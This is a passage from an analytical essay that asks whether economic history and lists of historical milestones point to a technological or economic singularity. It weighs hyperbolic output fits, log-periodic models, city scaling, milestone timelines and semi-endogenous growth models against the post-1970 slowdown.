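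When Roodman simulated many histories from the 10,000 BC figure, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The date is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. Raising or lowering the old figures by their margins of error moves it only to 2043 or 2050. Starting the data in one million BC gives 2041 if the figures after 1950 are ten-yearly and 2060 if they are annual.

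The equation does worse at predicting each figure from the one before. Its errors don't look random, because the high and low ones aren't mixed together. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high compared with the prediction, and since 1960 it has been steadily lower. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median blow-up year was 2031. Including the next nineteen years of data delayed it to 2047.

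The blow-up integral implies that, on a pure hyperbola, the time remaining before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate). For 28 years to remain in 2019, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year. It had doubled since 2000, which is an average of only 3.6% a year.

Roodman also applied the equation to population and to income per person. For population, the median year of blow-up is 2175. The income results are absurd, since most simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC blow up by 6600 BC. An equation with a single variable can't reproduce thousands of years of flat income followed by a sudden rise. In Kremer's account, that pattern came from population and technology acting on each other. The failure isn't visible when the equation is applied to total output, because most of the early growth in output came from population.

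### Waves that get faster

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, the physicists who called singularities mathematical idealisations, treated the unevenness as part of the law. In their 2001 paper they used De Long's series, among others, and fitted power laws whose exponent is a complex number. A complex number has an ordinary part and a part multiplied by i, the square root of -1. Raising the time remaining, T - t, to the power -m + iω gives

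(T - t)^(-m) × [cos(ω log(T - t)) + i sin(ω log(T - t))]

Output has to be an ordinary number, so only the cosine part matters. The formula they fit has the general form

Y = c₀ + (T - t)^(-m) × [c₁ + c₂ cos(ω log(T - t) + φ)]

This is a hyperbola with waves on it. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, each wave is shorter than the last by the same factor, e^(2π/ω). Suppose the singularity is in 2052 and each wave takes half as long as the one before. If one crest came in 1252, the next five would come in 1652, 1852, 1952, 2002 and 2027, and infinitely many more would follow in the remaining 25 years.

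A physicist might expect such waves in a system that looks the same only at certain magnifications, as a set of Russian dolls does. Johansen and Sornette found both population and output compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because early output figures are derived from population figures. The formula also has seven adjustable constants, three of which describe the waves. In the example above, two thousand years of data would contain only about five waves, and the earliest would rest on a handful of rough estimates. Errors in long economic series tend to come in runs, as Roodman's did, and Hanson's fit left fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. A cosine with an adjustable height, frequency and starting point can match many such runs even if they have nothing to do with a singularity. A fair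 test would estimate all seven constants from early data and then check whether later crests fall on the predicted dates.

### Why a growing city might need ever faster innovation

The other model that Sandberg classes as a complexity disaster is based on differences between present-day cities, so it doesn't depend on estimates for ancient times. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three colleagues published it in 2007. They found that wages, economic output and patents rise faster than a city's population N, roughly as N^β with β between 1.1 and 1.3. With β at 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person. Serious crime also rises faster than population, but the length of roads and cables rises more slowly because people in big cities share them.

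To get from this pattern to growth, suppose that a city's resources are kN^β, that maintaining each inhabitant costs R a year, and that adding one costs E. If the city spends everything on these two things, then

kN^β = RN + E dN/dt

and so

dN/dt = (k/E)N^β - (R/E)N

When β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources and the city stops growing. When β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1 and the city is already large enough to produce a surplus, N becomes infinite in finite time. If maintenance is small, the blow-up formula for powers gives a wait of about

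t* = E/(k(β - 1)N₀^(β-1))

which equals 1/(β - 1) divided by the initial growth rate. A city growing at 2% a year with β at 1.15 would have about 333 years.

Long before the singularity, shortages would stop the city's growth unless a major innovation reset the process. But the city would then be larger, and the time to the next singularity, t*, shrinks as the starting population, N₀, grows. Suppose that each reset comes after a tenfold increase in population and the constants stay the same. Each cycle is then 10^(-0.15), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the second takes 71 and the third 50, and infinitely many cycles fit into about 340 years. Innovation can therefore postpone the first singularity, but infinitely many innovations would be needed before a later one.

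This derivation assumes that a growing city follows the same curve that relates size to income across different cities at one date. Bigger cities may be richer partly because ambitious and skilled people move there, in which case adding people would raise income per head by less than the comparison suggests. The model also assumes, much as Kremer's did, that every surplus goes into supporting more inhabitants, which is no longer true of rich societies. The tenfold steps could not continue for long, because three of them would take a city from a million people to a billion.

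### Was the Industrial Revolution a single unusual event?

The historical record gives much less support to accelerating growth curves if the speed-up happened mostly at once. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel considers whether growth is likely to stay steady, rise sharply or fall towards zero. He examines what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy.

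Garfinkel agrees that economic growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not used before were, if anything, weak evidence against such a trend. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation. His main conclusion is that we know very little about growth before modern times.

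Roodman replied in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that a blow-up can occur even if the growth rate is not proportional to size. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent, B in Roodman's notation, is 1, but any B above zero is enough. This is correct and makes the hypothesis much harder to reject, though it does little to confirm it. When Garfinkel estimated the exponent from population data up to 1700, he got a range of about -0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and ends just below Roodman's estimate.

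The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that growth must have sped up before industry. If output rose fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied by 13,000 before the year 0. No plausible error in the data is that large. His argument shows that growth accelerated, but Roodman's series places most of that acceleration around 5000 BC, after which the rate changed little for thousands of years, as someone who believed in a separate farming era would also expect. Christiano himself pointed out that the result depends heavily on the estimate of growth after the year 0. If output only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of 100, which is far easier to believe.

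Garfinkel argues for a one-time change partly because many things changed together. Before industrialisation, most people worked on farms, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and hardly anyone did organised research. He mentions the historian Robert Allen's explanation that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing. The arrival of crops from the Americas, which could happen only once, also raised populations elsewhere. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something explains why they all came at once. Garfinkel answered that some of them may have set off others, though he admitted that accounts of how this happened are never fully satisfying.

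Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, takes the idea of an unlikely event further. He argues that at least six difficult steps had to come before the Industrial Revolution, dates it to about 1700 from output figures, and notes that it has happened only once in 300,000 years. That it happened only once is weak evidence that it was improbable, because other countries copied Britain once it had industrialised. Nobody can tell whether China or India would have industrialised independently a few centuries later.

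Even if Garfinkel is right, rapid growth could still lie ahead. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that if the economy has switched to a much faster mode before, it may do so again. Roodman added that Hanson's modes could themselves lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts for ten doublings and is 150 times faster than the last, the industrial mode would last 63 years, the next five months and the one after that a day. Infinitely many modes would then fit into less than 64 years. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence, and Karnofsky accepts that there is no strong reason to think the modes follow a pattern. But because the growth rate has already changed by a factor of a hundred, there is little basis for assuming that it will never change again.

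### Growth since 1970

The best data cover the period in which growth stopped accelerating. World output grew by 4.8% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 3.3% a year from 1973 to 2019. International Monetary Fund estimates for 2022 to 2024 are also a little above 3%. Slower population growth directly accounts for about 30% of the fall, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the rest.

The slowdown since 1973 counts against a hyperbolic trend, even one that spans ten thousand years, because a hyperbola predicts faster growth each time output doubles. Output doubled more than twice between 1973 and 2019. With Roodman's exponent, that should have made the growth rate about 2.3 times as high, but it fell by nearly a third. A slowdown of the same length in the Middle Ages would have been much weaker evidence, because output would hardly have changed.

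Hanson's preferred fit also fails to match recent growth. It implies growth of about 4% a year in 1970, rising to 5.5% in 2020 and eventually to 11%. The data he used add about 0.7 percentage points a year for improvements in the quality of goods, but the same allowance would bring recent growth only to about 4%. His general idea fits the record better than his numbers do, since it implies a roughly constant growth rate within a mode. The industrial mode may have a lower growth rate than he estimated and may not accelerate further.

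Johansen and Sornette had already interpreted the peak in population growth around 1970 as the beginning of the change of regime, which rounds off the curve before it reaches infinity. They may be right, but then both faster and slower growth would fit their theory. Slower growth is harder to reconcile with the city model, because innovations that arrive ever sooner to restart growth should not leave the world economy growing more slowly than in the 1960s.

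Slower growth best fits the idea of a one-time change, and recent work on productivity also supports it. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages, so its growth rate gradually falls. The yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) also find strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and report that professional forecasts follow it too. If they are right, productivity has been growing linearly between rare jumps rather than hyperbolically.

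Roodman's best reply is that steady growth needs explaining too. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, although population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, and he knows of no simple theory that would keep the rate so constant. Growth has also slowed before, in the first millennium and between 1913 and 1950, and both times it later rose to new highs. The slowdown since 1970 is therefore good evidence against a blow-up in the 2040s along the old curve, but much weaker evidence against another jump, because growth rates in the centuries before a jump might show no sign of it.

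## Can lists of historical milestones show that change is accelerating?

Figures for population and output can only cover the time since humans appeared, so some writers measure change by its turning points instead. They list major events, from the origin of life or even the Big Bang to the computer, and calculate the time between each event and the next. If the gaps shrink, they conclude that change is speeding up.

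The dates range from billions of years ago to a few decades ago, so these writers usually plot both the dates and the gaps between milestones on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis is a tenfold change. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the points form a straight line and infinitely many milestones fit before a definite date, as with shrinking doubling times.

### Hawkins's mindsteps

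The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking. Sandberg gives it as

M_n = -30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4^2 + ... + 1/4^n)

where M_n is the year of step n and negative numbers are years BC. The formula starts in 30,629 BC, when the bracket is empty, and continues with 6117 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926. Each gap is a quarter of the one before. The series in the bracket adds up to 1/3 if it goes on forever, so the dates converge on 98,048/3 - 30,629, or about 2053. Hawkins's next steps fall in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with infinitely many more in the two years after that.

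Hawkins had five data points, and the formula has three adjustable numbers (the start, the scale and the ratio of 4), which leaves very little data to test it with. The end date also depends heavily on the ratio. With the steps of 1543 and 1926 fixed, the dates converge on 2117 if each later gap is a third of the one before, and on 2021 if it is a fifth.

### Modis's S-curve

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used far more data. Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list that the biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. He grouped the dates into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and treated each cluster as one milestone.

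To get from gaps to amounts of change, he defined a milestone's importance as the change in complexity it brings, multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, so that

change = constant/gap

Modis counts one milestone as twice as much change in complexity as another if the gap before the next milestone is half as long. He never measured complexity separately, so by his definition "complexity is growing faster" means only that the listed events are closer together.

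He plotted change against each milestone's place in the sequence rather than its date, and fitted two curves. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last. The gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor, so all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. The other curve follows the rate of logistic growth, which rises in the same way at first but then peaks and declines. It fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and put the peak around 1990. On this curve, the next three gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years.

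A confidence level of 30% is no reason to reject a curve, so the data barely favour one over the other. Modis also applied his method to another author's list of 13 events and got a midpoint of 1860, which he called "exceptionally good agreement" while admitting that it must be partly luck. From the symmetry of his main curve, he inferred that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years left, though the spacing of inventions on Earth hardly seems to be evidence of that.

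### From an exponential to a hyperbola

Kurzweil replotted Modis's data and, as Sandberg reports, concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis's dates do not support this. The gap to the next milestone is about 125 years after the Industrial Revolution, 50 years after modern physics (around 1900) and 45 years after nuclear energy (around 1950), so the rate of shifts less than tripled in about 175 years. Doubling every decade would have raised it more than 100,000-fold.

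Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, noticed that Kurzweil had also misidentified the curve. A straight line on two logarithmic axes is a hyperbola, not an exponential. Korotayev fitted one to the milestones and found

shifts per year = 2.054/(2029 - t)

This gives about one major shift per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. The rate doubles each time the years remaining until 2029 halve, so a doubling that starts in AD 29 takes a thousand years, and doublings don't get as short as a decade until 2009.

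The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution. He found that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and calculated that the phases would shrink to nothing in 2004. Korotayev fitted his own equation to Panov's list and got 2027. He thinks the pace of change is passing an inflexion point, as population growth already has, and does not expect progress to become infinite on either of his dates. He republished the analysis as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

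Sandberg describes three other studies of this kind. Laurent Nottale and colleagues found that the main economic crises of Western civilisation come in accelerating waves, like those Johansen and Sornette fitted to output, and converge on about 2080. David LePoire sorted discoveries in physics into subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics. Progress in each roughly followed a logistic curve, and a larger logistic curve for all of physics had its midpoint in 1925, which would mean that physics has been slowing down for a century. Robert Aunger looked for transitions to new ways of controlling the flow of energy. The gaps between these transitions shrank over most of history, but the transitions themselves had stopped getting shorter during the last century, and he took this to rule out a singularity.

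### How to get acceleration from a village where nothing speeds up

Suppose that exactly one notable thing has happened in a village every year for a thousand years. A plot of the full record would be a flat line, since every gap is one year. But a local historian with room for seven events might choose these:

| Event | Years ago | Years until next event | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church built | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |
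| Bridge built | 400 | 250 | 0.63 |
| Railway arrives | 150 | 90 | 0.60 |
| School opens | 60 | 35 | 0.58 |
| Sports hall opens | 25 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Flood | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Bakery opens | 4 | | |

The gap between each event and the next is about 0.6 times the earlier event's age. On logarithmic axes, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, and the matching hyperbola reaches infinity today. A historian writing in 1900 would have listed the same church, bridge and railway, but would have ended with a mill fire and a new pump. The curve fitted to that list would have reached infinity in about 1900.

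The historian chose fewer events per century from the distant past than from recent times, but nothing in the village accelerated. A logarithmic axis encourages this choice because it gives the last ten years as much room as the whole period from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and a list that leaves part of the axis empty looks incomplete. The plot also restricts where the points can go. No gap can be longer than the age of the event that begins it, because the next event has to happen before the present.

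Modis's milestones look much like the village's. Every gap between milestones except the last is between a third and three-quarters of the earlier milestone's age, measured back from 2000. His method made a pattern like this likely, because he sorted the dates into time intervals that widen into the past and chose the widths so that each interval would hold one cluster.

Authors can produce this effect without cheating. Sandberg points out that more information survives about recent times and that recent events seem more dramatic. People can also easily choose events that fit their expectations without realising it, and those who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting a curve that has one. In an afterthought in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern of his milestones. Someone had told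 him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

The acceleration may still be real. Archaeology shows that stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, and economic data show that output has grown much faster since 1800 than it did before. A list of milestones adds almost nothing to this evidence, because the list would look much the same whether or not change had sped up.

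### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists. Only one event, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists, yet the two hyperbolas are nearly identical. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about such lists until he saw this result. He was also impressed that the 1960 population equation gives almost the same date.

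Because the two lists have no sources in common, copying can't explain their similarity, but a bias shared by both authors could. Both were writing around 2000, and each listed between two and three events for every tenfold increase in age. Any two lists like that will produce similar hyperbolas that go to infinity not long after the authors' own time, whichever events they contain. This also makes the match with the population date less surprising.

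The closeness of the fit is not strong evidence either. Korotayev's curves account for about 99.9% of the variation, but because the gaps between milestones run from decades to billions of years, even a curve that was typically wrong by a factor of two would account for about 98% on a logarithmic scale. The early milestones also don't help date the singularity, since moving it by a century changes its distance from a milestone a billion years ago by one part in ten million. The date depends on the last few entries, which recent memory distorts most. Panov and Korotayev used essentially the same list and got dates 23 years apart.

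Korotayev later reported in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) that cosmic development slowed down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang, which might be a sign of the same problem. Physicists count forward from the Big Bang, often on a logarithmic scale, so the events they list would tend to crowd together near it. However, the early universe did change extremely fast, so the pattern may be mostly real.

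### Modis against Kurzweil

Kurzweil used Modis's data in a plot of fifteen lists of milestones, which he presented as evidence from independent sources. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that one of the lists was his own average of thirteen others. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he had also supplied the dates for Boyer's list. One came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. These serious objections weaken Modis's S-curve as much as Kurzweil's line, and Modis conceded that the uncertainties were too great to take either fit seriously.

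Modis also argued that all natural growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil had said that technology was near the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. Since an exponential has no knee, Modis took the word to mean the point where growth begins to have a serious impact, and looked for that point in world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip. In 2006 he concluded that a quantity could grow by a factor of less than 100 after its knee, and in 2012 he lowered that limit to 14.

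In a reply published with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve but argued that a new one takes over when the old one is exhausted, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He therefore favored measuring calculations per second per dollar, which had grown at least exponentially for over a century, rather than the number of transistors. He dismissed population and economic output as irrelevant because they are not information technologies. Modis had already argued that a series of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve, but he could not show how high that larger curve goes.

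Modis's forecast for the Internet shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. He wrote that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would level off for a time at 33%. More than 90% of Americans now use the Internet, and use in the rest of the world has risen far above 33%.

Kurzweil did not defend the milestone plot in his reply. He based his case on computing, where people can at least measure the quantity that is supposed to be growing. Vinge, who also replied, thought the important question was how much computation and software it would take to create superhuman intelligence. If the singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, the spacing of past milestones has little bearing on it.

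### The forecasts come due

Forecasts test a curve better than fits to past milestones do, because nobody can choose future events to suit the curve. Twenty years after his first article, Modis pointed out in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033, which he suggested might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

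The latest milestone seems to have come early. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) uses a new list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and counts AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the Internet. He still finds that change is peaking about now, and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he again says that a slowdown may begin soon.

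If AI's milestone is the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 14 years after the exponential model's first predicted milestone and 11 years before the logistic model's. It also came 27 years after Modis's date for the Internet, compared with 45 years between the Internet and the milestone before it. By the formula in his 2002 article, this shorter gap means that change was still accelerating after its supposed peak in 1990. But another author could defend the exponential by counting the smartphone and gene editing as milestones, or defend the logistic by deciding that AI's real milestone is still to come, because neither Modis nor Kurzweil specified in advance what would count.

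## When do economists' growth models produce explosive growth?

Economists' growth models usually start from causes, such as saving, births and research, and calculate the growth that follows. They therefore give a reason for growth to follow a particular path, which a curve fitted to past dates or output figures does not. Whether growth explodes in these models depends mostly on one or two exponents, which researchers can try to measure.

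### Solow's model

The usual starting point is a model by Solow (1956). He assumed that the labour force grows at a constant rate, and that people save a fixed share s of output and turn it into capital, such as machines and buildings. Textbooks now usually write the model as

Y = K^α (AL)^(1-α)

dK/dt = sY - wK

where w is the share of capital that wears out each year and α is about a third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, because workers who already have machines gain less from extra ones.

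If technology and the workforce stay fixed, saving more makes a country richer but can't keep it growing. Suppose that both stay at 1, people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy grows until saving just replaces the worn-out capital, which happens when capital (K) is 8 and output (Y) is 2. If people then save 40%, output climbs to 2.8 over several decades and stops again.

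Lasting growth in output per worker therefore has to come from technology, A. In Solow's model, the modeller chooses the rate at which A improves, so the model produces explosive growth only if the modeller assumes explosive growth in A.

### Romer's paid researchers

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer built a model in which companies pay for research because they hope to profit from it. Economists call this an endogenous growth model because technology grows as a result of activity inside the model.

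Ideas differ from capital because many people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. A manufacturer who wants to double output needs a second factory and workforce but can reuse the same design. Doubling capital and labour is therefore enough to double output. If technology doubles as well, output more than triples in the equation above.

Nonrivalry also makes research hard to pay for. Reusing a design costs almost nothing, so if competition pushed prices down to the cost of production, nobody would recover their research spending. Romer therefore assumed that inventors have some monopoly power, for example through patents.

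In his equation for new ideas, L stands for the people doing research, weighted by their skills:

dA/dt = δLA

The growth rate of technology is δL, where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces steady exponential growth, and doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer pointed out that a large population is not enough to generate growth, because growth depends on the stock of skilled people.

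If the number of researchers keeps rising, growth speeds up. For example, if technology initially grows by 2% a year and the research workforce grows by a steady 1% a year, technology will be growing by 5.4% a year after a century. The level of technology then grows doubly exponentially, but it remains finite at any finite time, so there is still no singularity.

All this depends on A having an exponent of exactly 1. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Romer knew this. He wrote that he saw no evidence from recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

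### Jones's correction

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen enormously without any matching rise in growth. He replaced Romer's equation with a more general idea production function:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. Existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find if φ is positive, and harder to find if φ is negative, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

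Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^(1-φ). When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. This is what economists usually mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find. If φ is 0.5, for example, each researcher finds more ideas per year as A rises, but the growth rate still falls because the number of ideas found rises more slowly than A.

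With a fixed workforce, δL^λ is a constant, k, so this is the earlier power-law equation, dA/dt = kA^r, with φ in place of r. Its solution for φ other than 1 is

A = [A₀^(1-φ) + (1-φ)kt]^(1/(1-φ))

As before, growth is exponential if φ is 1 and gradually slows if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1, A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero.

A growing workforce can offset the increasing difficulty when φ is below 1. The growth rate δL^λ/A^(1-φ) stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast. If L grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If A grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1-φ)g. Setting these equal gives

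g = λn/(1-φ)

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty rises faster than growth in the workforce can make up for, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth in the workforce more than makes up for the rising difficulty, and growth picks up.

In the table, technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year, and λ is 1.

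| φ | Level after 100 years, fixed workforce | Growth rate by then | If the workforce instead grows by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 1.9 | 0.3% | Growth settles at 0.33% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.7% | Growth settles at 1% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1% | Growth stays at 2% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2% | Growth rate rises forever |
| 1.25 | 16 | 4% (infinite level in year 200) | Infinite level in year 110 |

Jones's model is called semi-endogenous because research produces the technology, but long-run growth depends on how fast the workforce grows. Doubling the number of researchers in Romer's model would permanently double the growth rate. In Jones's model, with λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, it would eventually make technology four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but growth would gradually return to its old rate.

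*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result in a model where saving funds both capital and research. It also finds that growth can fluctuate if existing knowledge hinders discovery strongly enough and old knowledge becomes obsolete. When knowledge rises above its trend, discoveries become so difficult that they no longer replace what becomes obsolete. The stock of knowledge then falls, discoveries become easier, and the stock rises above its trend again. The parameters for these cycles were chosen to test the theory, not to match a real economy.

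### What happens if the workforce stops growing?

If population levels off, the number of researchers will too, once no more people can move into research from other work. If φ is below 1, growth then fades, as in the second and third columns of the table.

A shrinking workforce has a more drastic effect. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only what today's workforce would do in 100 years. With λ at 1, the second column of the table therefore also gives the highest level technology can ever reach, which at φ = 0.5 is only four times today's level.

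With a shrinking research workforce, technology levels off at 7.4 times its starting level even with Romer's exponent of φ = 1. At φ = 1.25, it levels off at 16 times the starting level instead of becoming infinite, because the number of researchers falls too quickly for the feedback to produce a singularity. At φ = 2, technology would still become infinite after about 69 years.

The United Nations expects world population to start falling before the end of this century. Most semi-endogenous models therefore imply that growth will eventually fade unless machines can do research.

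### Adding capital to research

Researchers also use laboratories and computers. Johansen and Sornette describe a model based on Romer's framework in which capital contributes to both output and research. Write η for the exponent on capital in research. If the workforce is fixed and capital doesn't wear out,

dA/dt = bK^η A^φ

dK/dt = aK^α A^(1-α)

where a and b are constants. In Solow's model, capital eventually grows in step with technology, because a more productive economy can save more. If K stays proportional to A here too, the first equation becomes

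dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+η)

Technology therefore becomes infinite in finite time if φ + η is above 1, even if both exponents are below 1. Suppose φ is 0.6 and η is 0.5. Doubling technology alone would increase the flow of new ideas by 52%, and doubling capital alone would increase it by 41%. Neither increase is enough to keep technology's growth rate constant, because the flow must double each time technology doubles. But doubling both increases the flow by 114%, so the growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling.

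This derivation is slightly too simple, because capital takes time to accumulate and technology grows faster than capital near the singularity. Johansen and Sornette allowed for this by looking for solutions in which A and K are different powers of the time remaining, T - t. They found the same condition, that φ + η must be above 1.

The singularity may still be remote. If α is 1/3 in the example above, their solution is A proportional to (T - t)^(-17.5), so technology grows at a rate of 17.5/(T - t). If that rate were now 2% a year, the singularity would be 875 years away. With φ at 0.8 and η at 0.7, it would be 205 years away.

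Capital also matters when φ + η is below 1 and the workforce is growing. If technology multiplies labour as in Solow's equation, the formula that Le Van and colleagues derive for long-run growth reduces, for small growth rates, to

g = (λ + η)n/(1 - φ - η)

With n at 1%, λ at 0.5, and φ and η both at 0.25, technology grows by 1.5% a year. If the capital used in research stayed fixed, technology would grow by only 0.67% a year. As φ + η approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the long-run growth rate rises without limit.

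Any research input that grows in proportion to technology adds its exponent to φ. In Kremer's model, population growth creates a similar feedback, because better technology supports more people and therefore more potential inventors.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity, defined as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If λ is 1 in Jones's equation, this equals δ/A^β, where β is 1 - φ. Research productivity should therefore fall as technology advances if β is above zero, and stay constant if β is zero, as in Romer's model.

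Research productivity has fallen in every field they examined. In research on the density of computer chips, it fell eighteen-fold, as mentioned earlier. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s with no lasting increase in growth, and research productivity has halved about every 13 years. It fell by around 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, mentions a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

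Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly rate of progress gives an estimate of β. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35%, so β is about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. For the American economy, β is about 3.1, which makes φ about -2. Research productivity fell slightly faster in the chip industry than in the whole economy, but chips improved about twenty times as fast as technology in general, so research productivity fell much less for a given amount of progress in chips.

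These estimates assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, β is half as large too. The data only determine the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, but that is also what long-run growth depends on. The ratio is about 0.32 for the American economy, so if the research workforce grew by 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by 0.32% a year. Technology has grown faster than that because research effort rose by about 4% a year. Effort rose that fast because a larger share of people went into research, and that share can't keep rising forever.

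The same figures make it unlikely that capital in research could cause explosive growth in the whole economy, because η would have to be above β. If doubling all the people and equipment in research doubles the flow of ideas, η can be at most 1, far below the economy's β of 3.1. If duplication makes the returns smaller, η and β shrink together, so η stays below β. For chips, η would only have to exceed 0.2, but the industry's capital would also have to grow as fast as chip density, which doubled every two years.

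### Challenges to the estimates

Bloom and colleagues infer the growth of ideas from the growth of productivity, so anything else that slows productivity, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues tried to separate ideas from productivity by matching patents to nearly all American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same overall pattern, in which research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

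Fort and colleagues found, however, that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar had risen. Earlier studies had reported falling patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues saw a similar fall among companies listed on the stock market, but these account for a shrinking share of patents. Extra research spending also seemed to yield more than before. A company that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. Companies whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. Instead, the growth that companies shared regardless of their own patents fell after 2002.

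The implication for φ depends on what a patent represents. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, patents per unit of research effort measure δA^φ. They rise when φ is positive and fall when it is negative, so the finding counts against the estimate of -2. But φ would reach 1 only if patents per unit of effort rose as fast as technology itself. If each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, even a constant number per unit of effort would put φ at 1, as Romer assumed. Fort and colleagues relate productivity to the percentage growth of a company's patent stock, which fits the first interpretation better. They also acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find.

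Other explanations attribute falling research productivity to people or markets rather than to ideas getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that measured research productivity falls while research is expanding because people with different abilities move into it from other jobs, which would make the decline temporary. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead be harder to sell.

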